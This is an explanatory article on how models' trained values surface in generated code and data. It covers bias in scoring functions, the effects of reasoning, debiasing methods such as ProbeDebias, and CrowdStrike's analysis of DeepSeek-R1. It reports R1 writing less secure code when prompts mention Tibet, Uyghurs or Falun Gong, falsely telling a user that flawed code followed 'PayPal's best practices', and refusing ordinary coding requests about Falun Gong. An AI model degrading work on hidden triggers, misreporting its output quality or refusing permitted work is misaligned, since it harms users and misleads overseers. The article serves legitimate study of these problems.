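# How a Model's Trained Values Show Up in the Code, Data and Other Files It Produces

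## What does it mean for a model's values to show up in a file?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and then produces new text in response to requests. Most people know these models as chatbots, but much of what they now produce is files, such as program code, database designs, tables of sample records and data analysis scripts. A file that a model produces for use rather than conversation is called an *artifact*. Developers train models to have traits such as helpfulness, fairness or caution, and researchers have measured the resulting leanings mostly by asking the models questions. It is harder to tell whether the same leanings appear in artifacts, because an artifact usually contains details such as a column, a weight or a name rather than a stated opinion.

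Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text, using web pages, books and public code. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no training in how to behave. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with one marked as better, and adjust it until it favours the better kind. The model's *trained values* are the norms and leanings that this stage instils or strengthens, whether or not the developer intended them. Calling them values does not imply that the model believes or wants anything. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model's text can express.

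### One request and what comes back

Suppose the owner of a small firm types: "Build me an app that stores job applicants and ranks them." The request may not be all that the model receives. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before anything the user writes. Suppose the model then returns:

- a schema (the plan of the database's tables and columns) with a `gender` column that allows four answers;
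- a scoring function that gives each applicant a number, adding points for a degree and deducting them for a long gap in employment;
- variable names, among them `culture_fit`;
- three invented applicants, so that the screen is not empty;
- a test dataset of 500 more invented applicants, each marked "hired" or "rejected".

The last two items are *synthetic data*, which is written by a model instead of being collected from the world. The owner specified almost none of this, so the model filled each gap with a *default*, a choice it makes when a request doesn't specify one.

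A value shows up in an artifact when the artifact has a feature that favours some norm, group or interest, and the owner didn't ask for that feature and the task didn't require it. If the owner had asked for a ranking by experience, a function that rewards experience would reflect the owner's preference. If the job is driving a van, a column for driving licences puts non-drivers at a disadvantage, but the job requires it. The deduction for employment gaps does meet the definition, because it favours people who have never stopped work to raise a child or recover from an illness, and the owner did not mention gaps.

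The name fields are an awkward case, because the app has to store names somehow, but the task doesn't require a compulsory first name and surname, which suits some naming customs better than others. An omission can also reflect a value. A scoring function that never reads the `gender` column follows the norm that hiring should ignore sex, which most people would welcome. "Favours" is therefore a neutral word here, and a value found in a file is not necessarily a fault.

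Developers want models to exercise some judgment in these gaps. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, was revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that the aim is for models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec's text, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns of two opposite failures. Following instructions only literally makes a model least useful in the cases its user did not foresee, while privately deciding what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with the model's.

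Most of the Spec's rules are defaults in a slightly different sense, standing behaviours that users and developers can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). One of the Spec's five core values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI therefore presumably hopes that a hiring schema written by its model will follow good recruitment practice rather than the model's own theory of who deserves a job. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

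### Three causes, one output

The `gender` column allows four answers: female, male, non-binary, and prefer not to say. Post-training may have produced these options. If the people who compared responses tended to prefer the more inclusive one, the model could have learned to offer such options wherever it asks about gender, which would be a trained value.

The column could equally be a *corpus habit*, a pattern the model copied from the text it learned from rather than a norm it was trained to follow. Public code contains many registration forms. If enough of them have a gender field with four options, a model that only imitates will write one too, even in an app for booking tennis courts.

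Or the column could be a reaction to the prompt. Perhaps the owner mentioned that the firm is a charity with a diversity policy, or the system prompt described the product as a tool for equal-opportunity employers. In that case, the model matched its output to the wording, and with different wording the column might have had two options or not existed.

You can't tell from the column which of these histories produced it, since all three end in the same line of code. The deduction for employment gaps also has three possible origins. The model may have learned it from recruiters' advice pages, or the owner's phrase "reliable staff" may have prompted it. Post-training may also be indirectly responsible. If raters rewarded answers that looked thorough, the model may have learned to add more scoring factors, and employment gaps were simply the next one available. In that case the trained preference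 is for thoroughness and has nothing to do with careers, but an applicant who took two years off still loses the same number of points.

The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy. If the prompt is the cause, the user can reword it. If the model learned a habit from its training corpus, the developer can change the training text or use post-training to counteract the habit. If the cause is a trained value, the developer has to revisit the examples and comparisons that instilled it. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed, which is difficult because the causes interact. Post-training can strengthen a habit learned from the corpus, and it also changes how strongly a model responds to a prompt.

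### How post-training moves preferences

Arora and colleagues measured that last effect. They tried to induce 15 values, including empathy, fairness, privacy, creativity and deception, one at a time in eight openly available models from three families. Some were base models and others were already post-trained. One method was a system prompt that told the model to express the value. Another was further training on pairs of answers, which always rewarded the one answer in each pair that expressed the value. Each model then responded to 6,360 prompts on political issues, and the researchers counted how often the target value appeared.

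With a system prompt, the target value appeared in 1.2% to 1.9% of the base models' texts, about the same as with no intervention. The same kind of instruction raised the rate in post-trained models from roughly 3% to between 16% and 54%. Further training raised the rate to between 5% and 11% in base models, but only to about 4% in post-trained ones. So a model's readiness to take up a value from a prompt is largely a product of post-training, and a "reaction to the prompt" in the hiring app cannot be cleanly separated from what the developer did earlier.

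Training a model towards one value also led it to express related ones. Models trained towards creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained towards justice also expressed fairness. Other side effects were less obvious. Training for privacy made models refuse more harmful requests, while training for creativity made them refuse fewer and caused a larger drop than training for violence or deception. A developer who adjusts one value may therefore change seemingly unrelated defaults. The counts are somewhat uncertain because another language model did the labelling. When human annotators checked samples of the training data, they confirmed the label about 77% of the time.

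A more tightly controlled experiment shows how far post-training alone can push a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took three base models and a set of American opinion-survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which the share of examples carrying the first group's answer, *p*, rose from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. After training they computed an agreement score:

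Agr(*p*) = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ is the number of questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer, and *n*₂ is the number on which it gave the second group's. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both. Training *amplifies* an imbalance when the score is further from 0.5 than *p* is, on the same side. The amount of amplification is Agr(*p*) − *p* when *p* is above 0.5 and *p* − Agr(*p*) when *p* is below 0.5. If 70% of the examples were Democratic and the trained model agreed with Democrats 85% of the time, the amplification would be 0.15.

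The team compared five sequences of common post-training methods: imitation of example answers, alone or followed by learning from preferred and rejected pairs, by reinforcement learning from scored answers, or by both in either order. All five amplified the imbalance on questions the training had covered. The models also moved towards the majority group on other questions, but less, and the movement levelled off once *p* fell below 0.3 or rose above 0.7. Among copies of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending only on the mix of examples in the imitation stage. A second round of imitation on a balanced set brought the models back to roughly equal agreement, whereas training on balanced preference pairs changed them little.

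In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues found that their base models, before any post-training, picked the first option listed for at least 94.9% of survey questions. They concluded that such answers cannot count as values. Artifacts may be a better place than surveys to look for the habits a base model learned from its corpus, because continuing a half-written schema is ordinary text prediction. The experiment also found that scores on standard tests of social bias did not consistently follow the shifts in opinion. A model that answers survey questions like a Democrat won't necessarily treat people differently in other tasks, so it would be rash to use its survey answers to predict what scoring function it would write.

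### Why results from chat may not hold for files

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's preferences depend on what it is doing at the time. The team gave five models the same forced choices in five settings, which they call *deployment contexts*: as a plain question, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each time, the model reasoned briefly within the setting before choosing option A or B. The team collected more than 1.2 million choices.

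In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, 300 comparisons in all, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of them. For the one model they used as a control, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when they only paraphrased the prompt and 5% when they varied the randomness of the output. The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as lives saved, money gained and the model's own shutdown. The broad order of the outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The implied exchange rate between two outcomes (how much of one is worth how much of the other) also varied, with a median ratio of 2.47 between its highest and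 lowest values across contexts.

Most research on model values uses plain questions, but a plain question is just one context, and it often gives unusual results. All five models leaned further towards richer countries when asked plain questions than on average across the five settings.

The experiment covered only kinds of prose, so it does not show how preferences shift when a model writes a database schema, but it does mean we can't assume they stay the same. A schema is arguably further from a news article than a school essay is, and the shift could go either way. A leaning that is plain in conversation might vanish in code, or one that post-training has suppressed in conversation might survive there. The effect may also be small. When Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write free-form texts and scored the texts for emotion and personality, the ranking of the models changed with context,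 but the typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the variation comes from the text the models first learned from, and they leave open whether the preferences themselves shift or only the model's guess about what the user expects. For the hiring app, this is the question of whether the model's choice is a corpus habit or a reaction to the prompt.

### Who reads the files

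Someone who reads a slanted sentence in a chat can disagree with it, but applicants never see the hiring app's scoring function. If the function uses a *sensitive attribute*, a personal trait such as sex or race that a decision should normally ignore, it does so for every applicant. Someone may also copy the schema into the firm's next project, where its defaults become the starting point, or use the 500 invented applicants to train another model.

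The volume of such material is already large. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 stock-market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions, a figure LeMagIT used in the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). An AI company is not a typical employer, but ordinary software firms are moving the same way, and one of them has supplied unusually detailed records of what happened to code review.

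*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had ordered them to double their output with AI. It measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can inspect before they go in. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though the paper's main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, a factor of 1.46. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

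| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and most of the extra work went into approvals without comment. These figures come from one company that set no limits on its spending on AI tools, so they may not carry over elsewhere.

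The evidence from open-source projects is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the code than on the code itself. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

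Developers also use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. A reviewing model has trained values too, and if they resemble those of the model that wrote the hiring app, it may not flag the deduction for employment gaps.

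At the company that He and colleagues followed, the rates at which developers reversed or repaired changes stayed flat throughout, which suggests that broken code did not become more common. But those rates would not reveal a function that takes points off for a career break. The function runs without errors and returns a number for every applicant, so no one has a reason to open the file.

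## When generated code judges people, which traits does it count?

A colleague who skims the hiring app's scoring function might miss a rule that depends on sex, but a short test would find it. Score one invented applicant, change her sex in the record and nothing else, and score her again. If the two numbers differ, the function has *code bias*: it gives different results for different values of a sensitive attribute while everything else stays the same. As a formula, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be two values of the sensitive attribute and let *x* stand for all the other inputs. A function *f* is biased if, for some *x*,

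*f*(*x*, *a*₁) ≠ *f*(*x*, *a*₂)

This is a *counterfactual test*, in which researchers run the same task twice with one irrelevant detail changed and compare the outputs. Here the detail is an input to the finished function. In a separate test, researchers change an identity cue in the request itself, which they can do even when the task has nothing to do with people.

Under this definition, a bonus intended to help women counts as code bias, just as a penalty against them would. But the definition excludes some unfair rules. The deduction for employment gaps would not count, because the studies below do not list career breaks as a sensitive attribute, even though more women than men take them.

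### What researchers asked models to write

The earliest tests used function names that an employer would not write. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) tested Codex, InCoder and CodeGen, early models that mainly continued code. The prompts included unfinished functions with names such as `find_disgusting_people`, which took ethnicity as an input. An automated classifier then labelled the completed code as biased or unbiased. To complete such a function, a model has to treat some group as disgusting. The results therefore reflect associations in the training text, but are a poor guide to what a model would write for an ordinary client. Current assistants usually refuse these requests.

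Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used more realistic tasks in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*. They wrote 334 prompts about income, employability and health insurance. In each one they told the model that it "may choose to use any of the following attributes", and the list included age, race and gender. Their software extracted each generated function's inputs and the values the code compared them with, then ran the function on combinations of those values. In a manual check of one model's output, every function the software flagged was biased, and it caught 141 of the 153 biased functions. It missed some because no test applicant was older than 65.

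Depending on the model, between 13.47% and 49.10% of the functions were biased on gender, while at most 2.99% were biased on race. Results varied when requests were repeated. GPT-4-turbo produced an age-biased function in at least one of five attempts for 84.13% of prompts, but in all five for only 18.26%. The study also counted education as a sensitive attribute, which is debatable because many employers would call it a qualification.

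In *Bias Unveiled*, Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called Solar with 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, a licence or a university award. The model receives unfinished Python code that lists a person's relevant attributes, such as field of study, alongside sensitive ones. Following a neutrally worded comment, it writes the condition for selecting people. Solar then runs the finished code on people who differ in one sensitive attribute. For example, one function that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote to select suitable journalists excluded transgender people. Across four models, the share of runnable functions with some bias ranged from 28.34% for CodeLlama-70B to 60.58% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

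*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for bias in a program's logic instead of running the code. In its benchmark, the model first gets an unbiased function that scores, say, doctors on medical knowledge and communication. It then has to write a similar function for one of 540 occupations, 320 university subjects or 95 medical treatments, with sensitive attributes mixed into the list of inputs. A checking program searches the new function for lines that test a sensitive attribute and records how many points each group gets. Its results matched human labels on 96% of a 200-function sample, compared with 68% for GPT-4o acting as judge. This method works even on code that won't run, but it can miss a rule written in an unexpected form.

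Du and colleagues also asked the model for *unit tests*, the small sample cases programmers use to check a function. To test a function that measures leadership, for instance, the model had to invent people who should score highly.

### How the scores work

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, used FairCoder's function-writing tasks and its detector to study nine models, and summarised the results with three numbers. The *Bias Rate* is the share of programs that give at least two groups different scores:

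BR = (programs with unequal group scores) / (all programs)

*Preference Entropy* measures how evenly the points are spread. If there are *K* groups with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, each score is first divided by the total to give a share *p*ᵢ. Then

PE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The result is 1 when all groups get the same and approaches 0 when one group gets everything. The *Fairness Score* combines the two:

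FS = (1 − BR) × PE

Suppose a function gives women 2 points and men 1. Their shares of the points are 2/3 and 1/3, so the Preference Entropy is about 0.918. If the model's Bias Rate is 0.4, its Fairness Score is (1 − 0.4) × 0.918, or about 0.55.

An entropy of 0.918 looks nearly fair, even though a one-point advantage could decide who gets the job. Entropy also depends on the lowest score. If that score is zero or negative, Sun and colleagues shift all the scores up until the lowest is a tiny positive number. A function that gives women 1 point and men 0 therefore has an entropy close to 0, although the advantage is again one point. The Bias Rate is easier to interpret.

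Du and colleagues used a similar name for a different formula. Their FairScore is *R* + *E* − *R* × *E*, where *R* is the share of responses that leave out the sensitive attribute and *E* is the entropy. A model scores well if it either omits the attribute or treats groups evenly. With *R* = 0.6 and *E* = 0.918, this gives about 0.97, far above the 0.55 in the example.

The formulas do not explain all of the disagreement between the two studies. Du and colleagues found that Llama2-13B left the sensitive attribute out of 77% of its scoring functions on average, whereas Sun and colleagues classed 80% of the same model's functions as biased when it wrote code directly. Both used the same benchmark and the same kind of detector, so the difference probably comes from the set-up, such as the instructions around each task. These rates are more useful for comparing conditions within a study than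 for estimating how common biased code is in general.

### Does it help if the model reasons first?

Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as reasoning, before answering. First working out what a job requires might lead a model to leave sex out of the function. Sun and colleagues tested this by having each model write code directly and then with reasoning. Some models had reasoning built in, and the others received the instruction "Let's think step-by-step!" The prompts did not mention fairness.

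Reasoning lowered the mean Bias Rate from 0.64 to 0.40. The rate for medical tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.54, which was still the highest, and the rate for hiring tasks fell from 0.42 to 0.25. Preference Entropy hardly changed, rising from 0.81 to 0.83, so fewer functions were biased, but those that were biased were no less so. Code quality fell from 0.72 to 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale based on Pylint, a tool that checks for likely errors and poor style.

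These averages hide large differences between models. The row for the other six models below is an average of their individual results.

| Model | Bias Rate, direct | Bias Rate, reasoning | Quality, direct | Quality, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the other six | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
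| Mean of all nine | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Most of the fall in bias came from three models whose code also got much worse. Among the other six, DeepSeek-Coder-7B had the largest fall in both bias and code quality. Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning shifted these models towards discussing fairness and away from writing good code. Alternatively, because the detector looks for lines that award points to a group, a broken or unfinished function may pass because it has few such lines. For models that kept writing decent code, the benefit of reasoning was modest, and Qwen3-8B became slightly more biased.

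In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) extended the work on Solar and found that step-by-step prompting can increase bias. They told the same four models to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness. The share of biased functions rose from 60.58% to 72.65% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 40.06% to 55.51% for Google's codechat-bison, and it changed little for the other two. They argue that reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes. The results don't flatly contradict the nine-model study, which used different tasks and did not ask for fairness. The reminder about fairness may itself have steered the models towards demographic traits.

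The reasoning text gives some clues about how bias gets into the code. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased, and its labels agreed with human ones about 82% of the time. In medical tasks, 74.3% of the reasoning was biased, and biased reasoning led to biased code in 56.1% of cases. But unbiased reasoning also sometimes came before biased code, so a reviewer who reads only the reasoning can miss the bias. In one example, the model designed a function to assess candidates for a course in teaching computing. The reasoning included a warning against unfairly disadvantaging certain groups, but the code added a point for any applicant who was male or whose race was "minority" or "underrepresented".

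Sun and colleagues also built a repair called ProbeDebias, which edits the reasoning before the model writes any code. It has three steps:

1. The system adds a fixed sentence to the end of the reasoning: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes." It then measures how well the model predicts that sentence. The measure is the *loss*, the average of −log *p* over the sentence's tokens (words or parts of words), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A low loss means that the sentence fits what came before. A small add-on to the model, trained on labelled examples, widens the difference between biased and unbiased reasoning.
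2. If the loss is below a set threshold, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the reasoning. It shortens the text and removes any step that relies on a sensitive attribute.
3. The original model writes the code from the new reasoning.

On five models whose reasoning the detector had not seen in training, ProbeDebias cut the mean Bias Rate from 0.56 to 0.09. Quality barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76, so unbiased code probably doesn't have to be bad code. The best prompt-based alternative reached a Bias Rate of 0.19, with quality at 0.69. In a test on one model, shortening the reasoning without trying to remove bias lowered the rate from 0.584 to 0.299, so some of the gain comes from giving the model less text to build on. ProbeDebias did much less on unfamiliar material. On 32 of Solar's tasks, which involve traits that FairCoder lacks, such as religion and marital status, the share of biased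 programs fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%.

Other repairs identify the exact attribute at fault. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to avoid bias, leave out attributes that might cause it and think step by step, which lowered the share of biased functions from 59.88% to 32.34%. When they also gave GPT-4 the results of the failed tests, the share dropped to 4.79%. Unaided, GPT-3.5-turbo recognised only 18.84% of its own age-biased functions when the researchers showed them to it again.

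Rabbi and colleagues' system doesn't use test results. One AI agent reads the task and marks every attribute that the task doesn't explicitly need as off limits, and others then check and rewrite the code. With GPT-3.5-turbo in every role, three rounds of checking reduced the biased share from 48.40% to 16.91%. Bias involving employment status fell only from 22.16% to 16.62% and made up nearly all of what remained. The researchers explain that the reviewing agent, like the coding agent, treats employment as a natural thing to consider. If so, such a reviewer might also accept the hiring app's deduction for employment gaps.

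### Which groups do the functions favour?

The direction of the bias is some evidence of its cause. If a model has copied stereotypes from its training text, the functions it writes should favour men for engineering jobs. If fairness training has overcorrected, they should favour women for those jobs, or minority applicants for university places. FairCoder's results show both patterns.

Most models wrote scoring functions that gave women more points in hiring and admissions. They also tended to favour Hispanic applicants for university, and female and Black patients for treatment. For male-dominated occupations, CodeLlama followed the traditional stereotype, but the GPT models gave women extra points, with the explanation that this promotes gender diversity. That explanation is the clearest sign of a norm in any of these studies. However, a base model could have learned the same reasoning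 from company diversity policies, so the explanation doesn't prove that the norm came from post-training.

No such correction appeared for class or age. Most models favoured younger job applicants and students from high-income families. Every model gave more points to students whose parents had advanced degrees, which puts first-generation students at a disadvantage.

The unit tests were more stereotyped than the scoring functions, and nine of the 11 models had lower FairScores on them. When the models invented people with a given trait, they mostly made leaders male and white, and they tended to make sympathetic people female and Asian. All 11 models mostly made HIV patients male, and most also made them Black. Post-training may have taught models to be careful when they openly rank people by sex or race, but not when they invent people for a test. The two tasks also had different prompts,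 which could explain part of the gap.

The race results in Solar fit neither account. When their functions were biased on race, GPT-3.5-turbo most often selected Black people, codechat-bison white people, CodeLlama-70B Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku Hispanic and Asian people. Rabbi and colleagues argue that the tasks cannot explain these differences, since all four models had the same ones, and that the direction of the bias must come from each model's training data and alignment (the part of post-training that shapes its conduct). This seems right, but it doesn't separate training data from alignment, and those are the two causes that most need separating. Some of the leanings also rest on few cases. Only 4.31% of Claude 3 Haiku's functions, or about 70 programs, were biased on race. Selecting a group also doesn't always mean favouring it, since a function that selects Black people for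 a social benefit might reflect a stereotype about who is poor.

Two comparisons come closer to isolating a cause. Du and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code, left out sensitive attributes about as often as Llama 2 but treated groups less evenly when it did use them. This suggests that it learned the uneven treatment from that code. But Qwen2.5-Coder, also trained further on code, scored better than the general model it came from.

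The same team also changed the post-training of two Llama models, training them on a set of questions about stereotypes until "male" and "female" became more equally likely answers. They then checked the models' unit tests for personality traits, and the FairScores moved by no more than 0.03. At least with this method, the more balanced answers did not carry over to the test cases the models wrote. None of these studies gave the same tasks to a base model and its post-trained version, which would be the most direct way to tell a trained value from a habit learned from the pretraining corpus.

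### How much did the prompt invite?

The main objection to this research is that the prompts lead the models towards bias, so the studies measure obedience to a strange request. FairCoder shows the model an example that awards points for each listed attribute, then asks for a similar function with race on the list. A model that follows the example will write a rule about race, which it can hardly do without ranking the races.

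Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, varied how much choice the model had. They asked GPT-4o for functions that made yes-or-no decisions about people in three well-known datasets: German Credit (loan risk), Adult (whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year) and COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend within two years). For each dataset and prompt, they collected 100 functions, ran them on everyone in the data, changed one attribute and ran them again. They counted a function as biased only if the change altered the decision for roughly 10% of people or more, a threshold they chose themselves because they found no established standard.

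When the prompt required GPT-4o to use every attribute in German Credit, 62% of the functions were biased on sex. When the prompt let it choose the essential attributes, the figure fell by about two-thirds, to 21%, so the objection is partly right. But 78% of the functions for Adult and 74% for COMPAS were still biased on sex when the model had the same choice. Gemini, which the team tested only with free choice, gave similar results.

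The Adult and COMPAS tasks are to predict income and reoffending. Men on average earn more and reoffend more often, so GPT-4o may have used sex because it was trying to predict well. That would not explain its treatment of race, which is also correlated with income in the United States. None of its Adult functions counted as biased on race, compared with 99% on age and 78% on sex. Huang and colleagues also found that models rarely used race when they could choose their attributes. This pattern looks like a norm that protects race more than sex or age, and fairness training is a plausible source.

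The norm is sensitive to wording, however. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o which attributes such a decision needs before showing it the list, bias on race in COMPAS rose from 7% to 80%. Measured bias fell to zero for every attribute in all three datasets when the prompt explained what protected attributes are and named the one to treat with caution. Across these experiments, a few sentences in the prompt changed the results more than the choice between GPT-4o and Gemini did.

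All the prompts in these studies named sex, race or some other sensitive attribute. The owner of the hiring app mentioned none of these, and the model added the `gender` column itself. The studies don't measure how often a scoring function would use such a column when nobody had mentioned it, though the German Credit result suggests the rate would be lower than the headline figures.

Most of the models are also small or old. The nine in the reasoning study have between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and most have 7 or 8 billion. FairCoder covers nine small open models plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Solar's four date from 2024 or earlier. None is close to the strongest models available in late 2026. Still, better models may not have outgrown the problem. In FairCoder, GPT-4o left race out of virtually all of its hiring functions but used parents'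 income in about 40% of its admissions functions.

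## Does mentioning a politically sensitive group change the code?

Every function in those studies made decisions about people, so the models had at least some reason to consider sex or race, but a purely technical task gives them none. Suppose a developer asks for a login page twice and mentions the second time that it is for a bank in Tibet. The two pages should be equally secure. If the second is reliably less secure, the mention of Tibet has affected code that has nothing to do with politics.

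The best-known test of this kind is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike studied DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Because R1's *weights* (its parameters) are public, CrowdStrike could run the model itself, which rules out filters on DeepSeek's online service as a cause of the results.

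### What CrowdStrike tested

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. They kept the tasks fixed and changed only the system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", by adding phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company" or "based in Taiwan". The published list is consistent with pairing each of 12 customer descriptions with each of nine geopolitical phrases (each set includes a blank) and adding 13 named organisations, which makes 121 configurations. R1 attempted every task five times under each configuration, producing 30,250 answers.

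A second model then scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was right about whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time. The remaining errors could bias the comparison if the judge's input included trigger words such as "Tibet", and CrowdStrike does not state whether it did. Errors spread evenly across all configurations would only make a real difference harder to detect.

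When the prompt contained no trigger words, 19% of R1's answers included code with a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The rate rose to 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It did not publish the rates for those two groups.

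When R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the program, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, but told the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". Without the mention of Tibet, its code was secure. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used several triggers at once, asking for a complete web app for a Uyghur group. The app had a sign-up form and an admin panel, but R1 never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every app R1 built across the repeated runs had severe flaws, and 35% of them stored passwords with weak protection or none. The comparison app, a website for a football fan club, had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no count for it.

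R1 also refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. Sometimes its reasoning contained a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to "focus on the technical aspects" and a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but the answer was a one-line apology. Since there was no outside filter, this behaviour must come from the weights.

### How strong is the headline figure?

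CrowdStrike describes the change from 19% to 27.2% as an increase of almost 50%. More exactly, it is a relative increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike published no margin of error, but its design allows a rough calculation, which is not CrowdStrike's own. Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the baseline also has 250, the standard error of the difference (the typical amount by which it would vary by chance) is

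SE = √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

The rise is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, which would be moderate evidence if this were a single comparison planned in advance. But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, so we would expect one or two rises this large by chance even if no trigger had any effect.

If CrowdStrike's baseline pooled many untriggered answers, the rise could be as large as 2.9 standard errors. Comparing the answers task by task would probably reduce the uncertainty too, because it removes the differences between easy and hard tasks. But if mentioning Tibet affects the code for some tasks and not others, the uncertainty grows, because 50 tasks is a small sample.

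A much better test using CrowdStrike's data would combine the roughly 3,000 answers to all 12 descriptions that mention Tibet and compare them with the answers to the same descriptions without a place. With that many answers, a difference of two or three points would be detectable.

Earlier press figures suggest that part of the rise is unrelated to Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 *Washington Post* report on the same research, including rates that do not appear in CrowdStrike's own post.

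| Customer in the system prompt | Vulnerable code | Published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | November 2025 |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | September 2025 |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | November 2025 |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | September 2025 |

If the second row refers to a prompt that named no place, as the wording suggests, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, from 22.8% to 27.2%. That difference is about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The rows may not be fully comparable, since the 22.8% could be an average over several places or come from an earlier round of scoring. But the two rates are exactly 57 and 68 answers out of 250, which is consistent with two configurations of the same experiment.

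The Islamic State figure is harder to dismiss. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so perhaps 100 programs remained to score. Even with so few, the rise from 22.8% is about 3.4 standard errors. However, Islamic State is not sensitive only in China, and Western models refuse to help it too. The largest published effect therefore suggests that R1 writes worse code for groups that its training presents as bad, regardless of who condemns them. The refusals also complicate the comparison, because the tasks R1 completed for Islamic State may differ from the full set.

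Uren (2025) complained in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike might be cherry-picking. The 27% figure comes from one very specific scenario, and Uren assumed that the unpublished rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the other Tibet prompts were less striking. CrowdStrike could answer this by releasing all 121 rates.

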